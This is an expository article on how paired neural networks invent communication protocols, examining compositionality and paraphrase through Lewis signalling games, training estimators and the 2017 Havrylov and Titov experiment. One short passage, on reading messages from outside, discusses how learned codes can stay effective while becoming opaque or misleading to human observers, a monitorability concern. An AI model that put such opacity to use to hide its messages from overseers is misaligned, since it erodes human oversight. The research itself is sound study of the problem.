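# Compositional structure and paraphrase in communication protocols invented by neural agents

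## How neural networks invent a shared protocol

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that develop their own code because a task requires them to exchange information. In the usual experiment, two neural networks train together. The sender receives an input and produces a message, a short sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver has to act on that message. The experimenter assigns no meaning to any symbol. If training goes well, the two networks come to share a mapping between inputs and messages, which researchers call a protocol or an emergent language.

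Simulations of this kind are older than deep learning, but *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, dates the upsurge of the modern work to 2016–2018. Much of that work examines how closely the invented protocols resemble human languages, and the two resemblances most relevant here are compositionality and paraphrase. A protocol is compositional when the meaning of a message is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they combine, as with "red circle". It allows paraphrase when two or more messages carry the same content. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) points out that the most popular score for compositionality falls when a protocol has several wordings for one thing. A low score can therefore mean either that a protocol has no structure or that variation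 hides it.

### Lewis's signalling game

The set-up comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, which tried to explain how signs can get their meaning by convention. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) retells Lewis's example, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming, but only Paul Revere, who cannot see it, can organise the defence. The sexton hangs one lantern if the army comes by land and two if by sea. He follows a sender's rule, from states of the world to signs, while Revere follows a receiver's rule, from signs to acts, and both gain when the act fits the state. The opposite code would work just as well if both men switched to it. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium.

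The smallest signaling game has two equally likely states, two signs and two acts. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, shows that it has exactly two perfect codes, which differ only in which sign stands for which state, and describes how players who do no reasoning can arrive at one of them. The sender keeps an urn for each state, filled with balls that name signs, and the receiver keeps an urn for each sign, filled with balls that name acts. Both draw at random, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. Early chance successes make the same choices more likely, which leads to more successes and further reinforcement. Neural network training is far more elaborate, but it also works through trial, feedback and mutual adjustment.

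Besides perfect codes, another stable outcome is a sender that always produces the same sign paired with a receiver that always performs the best all-purpose act. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that a sender may also use one sign for several states, or different signs for the same state at different times, and neural senders do both.

### One round with neural networks

Most experiments use one of two neural versions of Lewis's game. The referential game, in which the receiver picks a target out of a line-up, was still a standard benchmark in late 2026, according to *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026). One round runs like this:

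1. The program draws a target, for instance a photograph, and some distractors.
2. The sender converts the target into a vector of numbers. From that vector a recurrent network, which builds sequences step by step, emits symbols until it reaches the length limit or a stop symbol.
3. The receiver converts the message into a vector too, and compares it with a vector for each candidate in the shuffled line-up.
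4. If the receiver picks the target, the round counts as a success for both networks.
5. The program adjusts the weights of both networks and starts another round, usually with many games in one batch.

The line-up affects what the message has to convey. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), the sender and receiver both saw the same two photographs, and each message was a single symbol. Success reached 99 or 100% in every configuration of the first experiment. One type of sender used only two distinct symbols even when it had 100 available, which was enough because choosing between two pictures takes one bit of information. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the task harder by giving the receiver 127 distractors and showing the sender only the target. Messages could contain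 several symbols. Because the sender cannot tailor its message to distractors it hasn't seen, the message has to describe the target well enough for any line-up the receiver might face.

In the reconstruction game, the receiver has to rebuild the sender's input from the message alone, with no candidates to choose from. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, chose this game because protocols from referential games are sensitive to the number and distribution of distractors. Their receiver outputs a set of probabilities for each property of the input, and the training error is the average cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the receiver puts less probability on the correct value. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the reconstruction objective contains only the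 target, so it never tests whether the same message would also fit a distractor. The referential objective scores the target against distractors directly.

### Inputs and the number of possible messages

Inputs come in two main kinds. In the simpler kind, the experimenter builds each input from attributes, such as colour and shape, and gives each attribute one of a fixed set of values, such as red or round. The experimenter therefore knows exactly what there is to communicate about each input. The sender receives a string of ones and zeros that marks the value of each attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues used two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each. Two attributes with 100 values each give 100² = 10,000 possible inputs.

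Photographs are more realistic, but they come without a list of attributes. The networks have to extract their own features from the pixels, or from the output of an image-recognition network, and those features need not be ones that people would name. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a pair of networks on photographs of objects and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The networks succeeded nearly as often as they had on photographs, so their symbols cannot have meant anything like "dog" or "car". Much of the evidence on composition comes from artificial inputs because most measures of it compare messages with a list of attributes.

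The experimenter also fixes the vocabulary V and the message length L, which allow |V|^L possible messages. If there are fewer messages than inputs, some inputs must share a message, and a perfect protocol is impossible. If there are equally many, a perfect protocol uses every message exactly once and has no room for paraphrase. If there are more messages than inputs, paraphrase is possible. Composition needs a vocabulary smaller than the number of inputs, since otherwise the sender could give every input its own symbol.

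In practice, the agents have far more possible messages than inputs. In one of the settings that Chaabouni and colleagues studied most closely, there are 10,000 inputs and messages have three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which makes 1,000,000 messages, or 100 for every input. A fully regular code would need only two symbols per message, but their networks could not learn with only one possible message per input. Across settings with at least 625 inputs, the smallest ratio of messages to inputs at which any run succeeded averaged 5.9. Havrylov and Titov used 10,000 symbols and up to 14 positions, which gives 10⁵⁶ messages of full length for about 74,000 training images.

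### Training through a discrete channel

Discrete symbols make training difficult. A network learns through small changes to its weights that lower its error. The standard method, backpropagation, finds these changes by passing the error backwards through every operation in the network. This works only if each operation responds smoothly to small changes, and choosing a symbol does not. Suppose the sender gives symbol *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* 0.4, and the program takes the likelier one. Raising *b* to 0.41 does not change the choice, so the gradient is zero. At 0.5 the choice flips abruptly, and the gradient is undefined. Backpropagation therefore cannot pass the receiver's error back to the sender.

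Some researchers avoid the problem by letting the networks exchange continuous vectors. Lazaridou and Baroni object that this in effect fuses the two networks into one, giving each access to the other's internal states. Discrete symbols keep the networks separate, and natural languages use them too. Almost all the studies that Bailey and colleagues review therefore keep the symbols and apply one of two remedies.

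The older remedy is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992. The sender draws a message *m* at random according to its own probabilities for the input *x*, the receiver acts, and the program records the reward R. It then moves the sender's weights in the direction

(R − B) × ∇ log p(m|x),

where ∇ log p(m|x) is the change in weights that makes this message more probable, and B is a baseline, usually the average recent reward. A message that does better than average becomes more probable, and one that does worse becomes less so. The rule never needs a gradient through the symbols. Its estimates are right on average but very noisy, because each round tries one message out of an enormous number while the receiver keeps changing as well. The noise gets worse as the game grows. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with over 1,000 distractors in which plain policy-gradient training,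 the family to which REINFORCE belongs, reached 76% accuracy on new inputs, and an added stabilising term raised that above 98%.

Experimenters commonly also give the sender a bonus for keeping its probabilities spread out. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) recommends this bonus so that the sender keeps exploring and does not settle early on a poor code. But the bonus also directly encourages the sender to use several messages per input, so some of the variation in a protocol trained this way may come from the training method rather than the task.

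The second remedy, the Gumbel-softmax estimator, rearranges the random draw. For each symbol *k* the program draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u), and adds the result to the logarithm of the symbol's probability. The symbol with the largest total is exactly a random draw from the sender's distribution. Now the randomness sits outside the network, and the only step that blocks the gradient is "take the largest". A softmax function can stand in for that step:

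w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ)

The result is a blend of all the symbols, with weights that sum to one. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single symbol.

A blend can carry much more information than a symbol, though. Havrylov and Titov found that networks trained on blends lost up to 20% of their success rate when they had to use real symbols at test time. The straight-through version, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced, solves this by sending the receiver the pure symbol during training. On the way back, the program uses the gradient of the blend as if the blend had been sent, which makes the gradient somewhat biased. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes how lowering the temperature reduces this bias but increases the variance.

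The straight-through gradient's inaccuracy matters little in this game. Havrylov and Titov compared its direction with an estimate of the true gradient. After 400 updates, the angle between the two was acute more than 99% of the time, so a small step still reduced the error. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did better when messages had only one symbol. Bailey and colleagues find no clear evidence that either method is better for producing compositional protocols. Rita and colleagues argue that Gumbel-softmax is a poor model of how language evolved, because the receiver's exact error reaches the sender, as if the two were mentally connected. Chaabouni and colleagues trained the sender with REINFORCE and the receiver with ordinary backpropagation. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* adopts a newer option, a vector-quantised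 bottleneck, which is a layer that replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned table and treats the entries as symbols.

### Sampling, entropy and perplexity

The sender assigns a probability to every possible symbol at each step of a message. Sampling draws each symbol at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different messages. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each step, so the same input always produces the same message. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled during training and decoded greedily at test time. Havrylov and Titov tried both at test time and found greedy decoding slightly but consistently more successful.

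The decoding method strongly affects how much paraphrase can be observed. Greedy decoding produces exactly one message per input, even if the sender would produce several under sampling, so it hides free variation between messages for the same input. A sender can still show some synonymy, for example by encoding red with one symbol in red circles and another in red squares.

Information theory provides measures of variation. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), is the uncertainty about its value in bits. It is zero if the value is certain and one for a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(M|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the message M once the input X is known. Mutual information, I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X), is the amount of information the message contains about the input. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy and can be interpreted as the effective number of equally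 likely options.

Suppose three possible senders each receive an input that is red or blue with equal probability. The first always produces *a* for red and *c* for blue. The second produces *a* or *b* for red, with equal probability, and *c* for blue. The third produces *a* or *b* for red and *b* or *c* for blue, with equal probability in each case.

| | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
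| Entropy of the messages | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Conditional entropy, given the input | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Best possible success rate | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Sender 2's paraphrase for red is harmless because every message still identifies the input. Sender 3 varies its messages more but conveys less information, because *b* now stands for both colours. For red alone, both senders have a perplexity of 2, so high perplexity is not enough to distinguish harmless paraphrase from ambiguity. This matters because the first claim that neural networks paraphrase, by Havrylov and Titov, rests partly on perplexity.

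### Held-out combinations

Success on the training inputs is weak evidence that a protocol has structure. If enough messages are available, the sender can give every input an arbitrary string, and the receiver can memorise them all and score perfectly. Experimenters therefore leave some combinations of values out of training. Chaabouni and colleagues give the example of networks that train on blue triangles and red circles and are then tested on blue circles. The sender has to describe a new combination of familiar values with a message it has never used, and the receiver has to reconstruct the object from that message.

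Chaabouni and colleagues trained on 90% of the possible inputs, tested on the other 10%, and counted only runs that exceeded 99.9% training accuracy. Such a test can show more when the input space is large. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a network sees each colour with about 90 different shapes during training, which is plenty of evidence that colour and shape vary separately. Two attributes with four values each make only sixteen inputs, few enough to memorise, and a 10% test set would hold one or two of them.

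### Reading the messages from outside

Neither game rewards a protocol for being readable to anyone but the receiver. Denamganaï proves a version of this for a related system, in which one network describes a language model's internal state in English and a second rebuilds the state from the description. If someone consistently relabels the descriptions and makes the second network undo the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but an outside reader reads different claims. Similarly, swapping an invented protocol's symbols for red and blue in both networks does not change the success rate. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how far the language that pretrained models use in referential games becomes hard for outside observers to interpret.

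An observer must work out a protocol's meaning from pairs of inputs and messages. Lazaridou and Baroni compare this to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, with no guarantee that anything known about human communication applies. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, a regular compositional protocol needs a dictionary of only 200 entries, which also lets the observer interpret messages about combinations they have never seen. An arbitrary protocol needs 10,000 entries, one for each combination, and knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. If the protocol has paraphrases, a dictionary that lists one symbol for each meaning is incomplete. For example, an observer of sender 2 who has learned only that *a* stands for red will miss half of the messages about red.

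## The 2017 experiment that reported composition and paraphrase

In 2017 Havrylov and Titov reported that two networks had invented a code with "a degree of compositionality and variability". By variability they meant that the code could express the same information in different ways. Earlier pairs of networks had exchanged single symbols, which have no parts to combine. Havrylov and Titov let the sender use sequences of symbols and then looked for structure in them.

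### The networks and the game

The pictures came from Microsoft COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with captions written by people. The final test used more than 40,000 of the photographs. VGG, an image-recognition network already trained to classify objects, converted each photograph into a long list of numbers, and the two networks received these lists instead of pixels.

The sender was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, with a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols. Havrylov and Titov trained separate models with different limits on message length, up to 14 symbols. A second LSTM read the message and turned it into a vector g with as many numbers as an image has features. The receiver scored each candidate image by multiplying its features f by g, number by number, and adding up the results. It then picked the image with the highest score from the target and 127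 distractors. Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

The training error was a hinge loss, summed over the distractors d:

loss = Σ_d max(0, 1 − f(t)·g + f(d)·g)

Here t is the target. A distractor adds nothing to the loss if the target outscores it by at least one point. If the target scores 3.0, a distractor at 1.5 adds nothing and one at 2.4 adds 0.4. Because each score is a product with VGG's features, the receiver must give nearly the same score to two photographs that VGG represents in nearly the same way.

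Havrylov and Titov trained this system with both REINFORCE and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, tuning the learning rate for REINFORCE and the temperature for Gumbel-softmax. Gumbel-softmax learned faster and, except when messages had only one symbol, produced more successful protocols. It also learned faster when they allowed longer messages, which surprised them because each extra position multiplies the number of possible messages by 10,000. With REINFORCE, message length had no clear relation to learning speed. The unconstrained model in their later comparisons picked the right photograph 95.65% of the time.

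Mihai and Hare (2021) reproduced the result in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, but their system learned properly only after they gave both networks batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. The original paper does not mention this step.

### Symbol 5747

To see what the messages meant, Havrylov and Titov used the model whose messages were limited to five symbols. They picked a random photograph of an animal, generated its message, and then randomly selected other photographs whose messages began with the same one, two or three symbols. They did the same with a photograph of food.

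Photographs whose messages began with 5747 showed animals, and those whose messages began with 5747 5747 7125 showed a particular type of bear. But photographs whose messages had 5747 in third position had nothing obvious in common. Lazaridou and Baroni give the example of 5261 2250 5211, a message for pizza, in which the first symbol marks food, the second narrows it to baked food, and the third to pizzas.

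This is hierarchical prefix coding. The first symbol selects a broad category, and each later symbol selects a subdivision of what the earlier symbols selected. The Dewey system in libraries works the same way. In 599, the number for mammals, the 5 stands for science, the first 9 for animals and the second 9 for mammals, so the meaning of a 9 depends on the digits before it. Likewise, the second 5747 in the bear message must mark some subdivision of animals rather than mean "animal" again.

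A prefix code has structure, and an observer who knows the symbols for the broad categories can partly understand a message about an unfamiliar picture. Havrylov and Titov suggest that the scheme helps the sender describe images it has never seen. But a prefix code is much harder to learn than a regular code. Suppose there are ten categories, ten kinds within each, and ten colours. If each symbol had a fixed meaning in its own position, a dictionary would need 30 entries. If the meaning of each symbol depends on all the symbols before it, the dictionary needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 entries, because "brown" for bears and "brown" for dogs may be different symbols.

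Havrylov and Titov remark that natural language "uses other principles to ensure compositionality". In English, "bear" means roughly the same thing in "brown bear", "a bear in the snow" and "the man photographed a bear". A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that published the paper, argued that if 5747 represents animals, it should do so in any position, as a word does. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors replied but still wanted them to tone down the claim of composition.

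The evidence is also thin. Havrylov and Titov show sample photographs but don't count how many messages starting with 5747 belong to animals, or how many animals get a message that starts with another symbol. The second count matters for paraphrase because another opening symbol for animals would be a synonym. They tested the effect of position on only one symbol, and did not examine the REINFORCE protocol in this way. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) lists the finding among many that rest on manual inspection, and Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, argue for measurement instead of "eye-balling". In simpler games, they found that the protocols produced by straight-through Gumbel-softmax were more compositional when messages were longer and less compositional when vocabularies were larger. By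 that standard, Havrylov and Titov's 14 positions would have helped compositionality, and their 10,000 symbols would have hurt it.

### Where the animals came from

VGG had learned to sort photographs by the kind of object in them before the game began, so the category "animal" may have come from VGG, and the two networks may only have passed it on. Mihai and Hare tested this by running the same game with three versions of VGG: one with its usual pretrained weights, one with fixed random weights, and one that started from random weights and learned during the game. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cars and birds, and allowed messages of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100.

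They then looked at how the receiver ranked all 128 candidates after reading a message. If messages described the kind of object, the other pictures of that kind should rank near the top, at 7.35 on average. If messages were hash codes, which identify a picture arbitrarily without describing it, their average rank would be about 60.

| Version of VGG | Success rate | Average rank of same-class pictures |
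|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90% | 46.25 |
| Random, fixed | 93% | 51.65 |
| Learned by playing | 94% | 57.14 |

Pretraining clearly helps, but even the pretrained version is much closer to hashing than to naming objects. The most successful pair also sent the messages least related to object classes. Giving the sender and receiver differently cropped and recoloured copies of each picture can make the game favour meaning. When Mihai and Hare did this, the self-taught version improved to an average rank of 42.37, although its success fell to 72%. Their pictures and vocabulary were much smaller than Havrylov and Titov's, so the exact figures may not carry over to COCO.

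The noise experiment in *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) is a similar warning, but it fits this case less well. The sender in that game saw both pictures, and swapping the target on a pair of noise images changed its preferred symbol more than 99% of the time. This suggests that its symbols described a difference between the two inputs. Havrylov and Titov's sender never saw the distractors, so its symbols could not have described such a difference.

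### What perplexity can show

Havrylov and Titov's evidence for paraphrase is the sender's perplexity, which they computed for each maximum message length. Perplexity was fairly high and grew with length under Gumbel-softmax, and grew more slowly under REINFORCE. They concluded that several paraphrases encode the same content.

Part of this claim is well supported. A sender with high perplexity produces many different messages for one photograph, and sampled messages succeeded almost as often as greedily decoded ones. Most of those different messages must therefore have been clear enough for the receiver to identify the photograph.

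But two messages can both work without having the same content. For a photograph of a girl with an umbrella next to a red bus, one message might pick out the girl and the umbrella, and another the bus and the wet street. Either is probably enough to find the photograph among 127 random others. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, note that one image can often have several distinct human captions, and "a girl with an umbrella" is not a paraphrase of "a red bus in the rain".

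A rough calculation shows how much room the sender has. Suppose a message fits a fraction p of all photographs, and the receiver guesses among the candidates that fit. Its expected success rate with 128 candidates is

(1 − (1 − p)^128) / (128p)

For this to equal 95.65%, p must be about 1 in 1,400, or about 10.5 bits of information. Five symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 66 bits, and a busy street scene contains far more than 10.5 bits of detail. Many different selections of detail would therefore provide enough information.

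Some of the variation may also be in symbols that hardly affect the receiver's choice, such as the last few in a message. The sender can vary these without hurting performance. Messages that differ only there have the same content, but only in the way that a sentence keeps its content whether the speaker adds "um" or "er" at the end. Perplexity is high in all of these cases because it depends only on the sender's probabilities. Telling them apart requires looking at what the receiver does with each message.

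The referential game doesn't guarantee that a message has any stable content. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that if the receiver can be any function, the best possible loss depends only on how evenly the sender spreads the inputs over the messages. With one distractor, the sender has to minimise Σ P(m)², the sum of the squared message probabilities. A sender that assigned messages to pictures at random could achieve this, as long as it used all messages equally often. In their experiments with pictures of coloured shapes, pictures that shared a message varied only 18% less than pictures grouped at random after training on the referential game, and 48% less after training on reconstruction. The theorem doesn't fully apply to Havrylov and Titov's receiver, which had to score pictures using VGG's features and so could not use arbitrary assignments of messages to pictures. Still, any stable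 meaning in their protocol comes more from those features than from the reward for winning.

### Variation and the training method

The difference in perplexity between the two training methods suggests that some of the variation is a by-product of training. Both methods used the same game and networks, so if the task itself called for several wordings, REINFORCE should have produced about as many as Gumbel-softmax. Havrylov and Titov also trained versions in which the network learned its own Gumbel-softmax temperature. These had lower perplexity at every message length and did 0.8% better at the game on average, so the sender evidently didn't need the extra variation.

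One plausible mechanism is that REINFORCE makes each successful message more probable, so the sender tends to settle on a few messages. Gumbel-softmax passes a gradient to every symbol in the blend, including the ones the sender did not choose, so alternatives can stay in use. Neither Havrylov and Titov nor their reviewers tested this. One reviewer asked whether they had tried adding an entropy bonus to REINFORCE, which would have shown how much the perplexity gap depends on such settings.

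Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found that temperature has a similar effect in a game where they could calculate exactly how much information the sender had to convey. The sender saw an eight-bit number, the receiver already knew some of the bits, and the sender had one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024 to convey the rest. If the receiver lacked three bits, eight messages would suffice, but the sender could have used up to 256, one for each number. Successful pairs stayed close to the minimum whether they were trained with REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax, or a third method that trains the sender much as REINFORCE does and the receiver by backpropagation. Lower Gumbel-softmax temperatures brought them closer to it. Their senders therefore had little synonymy across inputs. But Kharitonov and colleagues decoded greedily at test time, which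 hides the kind of variation that Havrylov and Titov measured.

### Pulling the messages towards English

Havrylov and Titov also tried to make the protocol more like natural language. They trained a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, on the captions of half of their training photographs. They then trained the sender and receiver on the other half with an extra penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the sender's distribution q(m|x) over messages m for a picture x and the language model's distribution p(m). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

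The penalty has a side effect, which becomes visible if one averages it over all pictures:

average penalty = I(X;M) + D(q(M) ‖ p(M))

The second term is the one Havrylov and Titov wanted. It measures how far the messages as a whole are from English. The first term is the mutual information between pictures and messages. The sender is therefore penalized for every bit it conveys about the picture, and it could avoid the penalty by producing random, well-formed captions unrelated to the picture. This may explain much of the fall in success from 95.65% to 52.51%. By the calculation above, a 52.51% success rate means that a message fits about 1 picture in 87. A reviewer thought it hard to conclude much from the result and suggested varying the strength of the penalty to show the trade-off between naturalness and success.

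Havrylov and Titov point out that a protocol can have the statistics of English without giving words their English meanings, so "red" might come to mean blue. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, confirmed that this problem occurs in practice. They trained a French-to-English network and an English-to-German network to produce good German together. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Rewarding probable English raised the English score to 21.63, and also rewarding English that matched a picture of the scene raised it to 23.65. In an invented example, Lee and colleagues show that a sender that only has to sound English could express "2 elephants and 1 lion" as "democracy is a political system".

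As a more direct remedy, Havrylov and Titov trained the sender on human captions for a quarter of the photographs while it played the game with the rest. The game made no difference to the quality of the captions, which scored 0.195 on one version of BLEU with or without it, but it made them about one word longer.

### Do the symbols act like words?

The omission score is meant to show whether some words in a message matter more than others. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) introduced it in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, for networks that process English. They deleted one word from a sentence and measured how much the network's internal representation changed. In a network that predicted pictures from captions, deleting "pizza" from a caption changed the best-matching picture from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes. Nouns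 had high scores and function words such as "the" had low ones.

Havrylov and Titov measured how removing a symbol from a message affects the receiver. A symbol's omission score is the probability the receiver assigns to the target after the full message, minus the probability it assigns after the message without that symbol. A message's score is the highest score among its symbols. For comparison with human language, they trained a receiver on pictures and their English captions, following an earlier model called Imaginet.

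| Messages | Success rate | Updates in training | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, no constraint | 95.65% | 27,600 | 0.193 |
| Invented, with language-model penalty | 52.51% | 11,600 | 0.258 |
| Human captions | 52.51% | 16,100 | 0.287 |

In the unconstrained protocol, deleting the most important symbol lowers the target's probability by 19 percentage points, compared with 29 for human captions. Havrylov and Titov infer that the protocol spreads information over its symbols, which probably act more like letters or syllables than like words. The penalty closes most of the gap with human captions.

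A weakness of the comparison is that Havrylov and Titov do not report the starting probabilities, which limit how far each probability can fall. The hinge loss doesn't determine them either. It is zero when the target outscores all 127 distractors by exactly one point, yet the target's probability is then only 1/(1 + 127/e), about 2%. If the starting probabilities roughly matched the success rates, the unconstrained protocol would lose about a fifth of its probability and human captions more than half, a larger contrast than the reported drops suggest. But the table doesn't show whether they matched.

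A low score can also come from redundancy. In 5747 5747 7125, deleting either copy of 5747 leaves 5747 7125, which still begins with the symbol for animals. The receiver would still get the broad category, even if 5747 acted exactly like a word. Similarly, a listener who misses one "bear" in "a bear, a big brown bear" loses little information.

Later evidence partly supports the comparison with letters. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) describes a method for extracting morphemes, the smallest pieces of a message that have a meaning, from invented languages. Many of the morphemes it found consist of more than one symbol, so treating every symbol as a word would misread them. Each morpheme tended to have a single basic meaning, which suggests some composition among these larger pieces. It was also more common for one meaning to have several forms than for one form to have several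 meanings. Those languages therefore had synonyms of the sort that Havrylov and Titov inferred from perplexity, but here the method matched the forms to their meanings.

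## What makes a protocol compositional

Havrylov and Titov disagreed with a reviewer of their paper about how far a prefix code counts as compositional. The answer depends on the definition of compositionality, which philosophers and linguists have debated for decades. Only some definitions count a protocol with synonyms or free word order as compositional.

### The principle and its formal version

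Under the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, points out that everyone tacitly takes this to mean that it depends on nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the principle as a basic presupposition of most current work on meaning. People often call it Frege's principle, but according to Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, the logician Gottlob Frege never explicitly formulated it. His student Rudolf Carnap did, and named it after him.

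In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form. For two parts, it is

m(F(e₁, e₂)) = G(m(e₁), m(e₂))

Here m assigns meanings to expressions, F is a rule of grammar that joins two expressions, and G is an operation that joins their meanings. If F puts "red" in front of "circle", G might take the set of red things and the set of circles and return whatever is in both.

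It follows that swapping a part for a synonym can't change the meaning of the whole. If "biblioklept" means "book thief", then "biblioklepts steal" has to mean "book thieves steal". *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) shows that this substitution test is equivalent to the formula, provided that synonyms fit into the same constructions. Refuting a claim of compositionality therefore requires two parts with the same meaning that give different results in the same construction.

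For invented protocols, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, use this version:

f((d₁, d₂)) = f(d₁) ∘ f(d₂)

The d's are concepts such as blue and circle, f gives the message for a concept or a combination of concepts, and ∘ is an operation that combines messages. The simplest such operation writes one message after the other. If f(blue) is *b* and f(circle) is *c*, then the message for a blue circle must be *bc*.

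Montague's formula maps expressions to meanings, so it allows paraphrase, where two expressions share a meaning. The version for protocols maps meanings to messages, and because f is a function, each meaning gets exactly one message. The formula can describe a sender that uses two messages for the same input only if f returns a set of messages.

Linguists call a ban on paraphrase "reverse compositionality". Under this principle, expressions with the same meaning must have the same structure, and their corresponding parts must mean the same. "Book thief" and "biblioklept" could not then be synonyms, since only the first has two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that semanticists do not widely assume this stronger principle, and ordinary compositionality doesn't imply it.

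### Four codes for four objects

Suppose there are only four inputs (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square) and a learner has seen the messages for the first three. The learner assumes that the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape, and reuses known symbols where possible.

| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square (held out) | Learner's guess |
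|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ac | ad | bc | bd | bd |
| Synonym | ac | ed | bc | bd | bd |
| Free-order | ac | ad | bc | db | bd |
| Entangled | ac | bd | bc | ad | bd |

The learner makes the same guess every time, because in each code *b* appears in the message for the blue circle and *d* in the message for the red square. The codes differ in what happens after that guess.

The guess is right with the regular code. It is also right with the synonym code, where red is *a* in circles and *e* in squares, because only the symbol for red varies. If the experimenter had held out the red square instead, the learner would have guessed *ad*, but the sender's message would have been *ed*, which contains a symbol the learner didn't know. A test on a single combination can therefore miss a synonym. English also has synonyms with restricted uses. "Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same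 thing. We can say "Jacques is likely to leave" but not "Jacques is probable to leave."

The free-order code is identical to the regular code on the three training inputs, so no learner could predict that the blue square would be *db*. If the learner must produce the sender's exact message, *bd* is wrong. If it only has to understand *db*, it can ignore the order and read *b* as blue and *d* as square. A learner that relies on position would fail, because it has never seen *d* first or *b* second.

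In the entangled code, the learner's guess *bd* already means red square, so a receiver that knows the code will pick the wrong object. The learner also misunderstands the sender's real message, *ad*. It has seen *a* only in the message for a red circle and *d* only in the message for a red square, so it will probably take *ad* to mean red square too.

Montague's formula separates the codes in the same way. In the synonym code, *a* and *e* both mean red, and every message stands for the overlap of its two parts' meanings. The free-order code works the same way if the grammar allows either order. In the entangled code, *a* would have to mean red in *ac* and blue in *ad*. But if the operation in the protocol formula only writes one fixed symbol after another, only the regular code counts as compositional. The standard measures, covered in the next section, are often similarly strict about variation.

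### The triviality objection

The entangled code fails Montague's formula only if *a* and *b* have to be colour words. Suppose instead that *a* means "red circle or blue square", *b* means "red square or blue circle", *c* means circle and *d* means square. The code is then perfectly compositional, because each message refers to the overlap of its two symbols' meanings. For example, *a* and *c* overlap in the red circle, and *b* and *d* overlap in the red square.

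If symbols can mean any set of inputs, every protocol that gives each input its own message is compositional, even if a computer picked the messages at random. For example, let a symbol in a given position mean the set of all inputs whose messages have that symbol there. The only input that belongs to the sets for all of a message's symbols is then the one the message stands for. Compositionality defined this way can't distinguish between unambiguous protocols.

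Several logicians have proved more general results. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, starts from an arbitrary assignment of meanings m and constructs a new one, μ, such that

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Zadrozny replaces the meaning of each expression with a function, in effect a table of what the expression produces with everything that can follow it. One entry stores the old meaning. In the table for "high", the entry for "wall" gives a high wall, and the entry for "seas" gives the open sea, even though the idiom "high seas" has nothing to do with height. The idiom becomes compositional simply because the table lists it. Zadrozny concludes that the standard definition of compositionality is "formally vacuous".

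Theo Janssen had proved a related theorem in 1983 that changes the grammar instead of the meanings. For any set of strings that a program can list, and any assignment of meanings to them, some set of rules for building the strings makes the assignment compositional. These rules may have nothing to do with how anyone would naturally divide the strings into parts.

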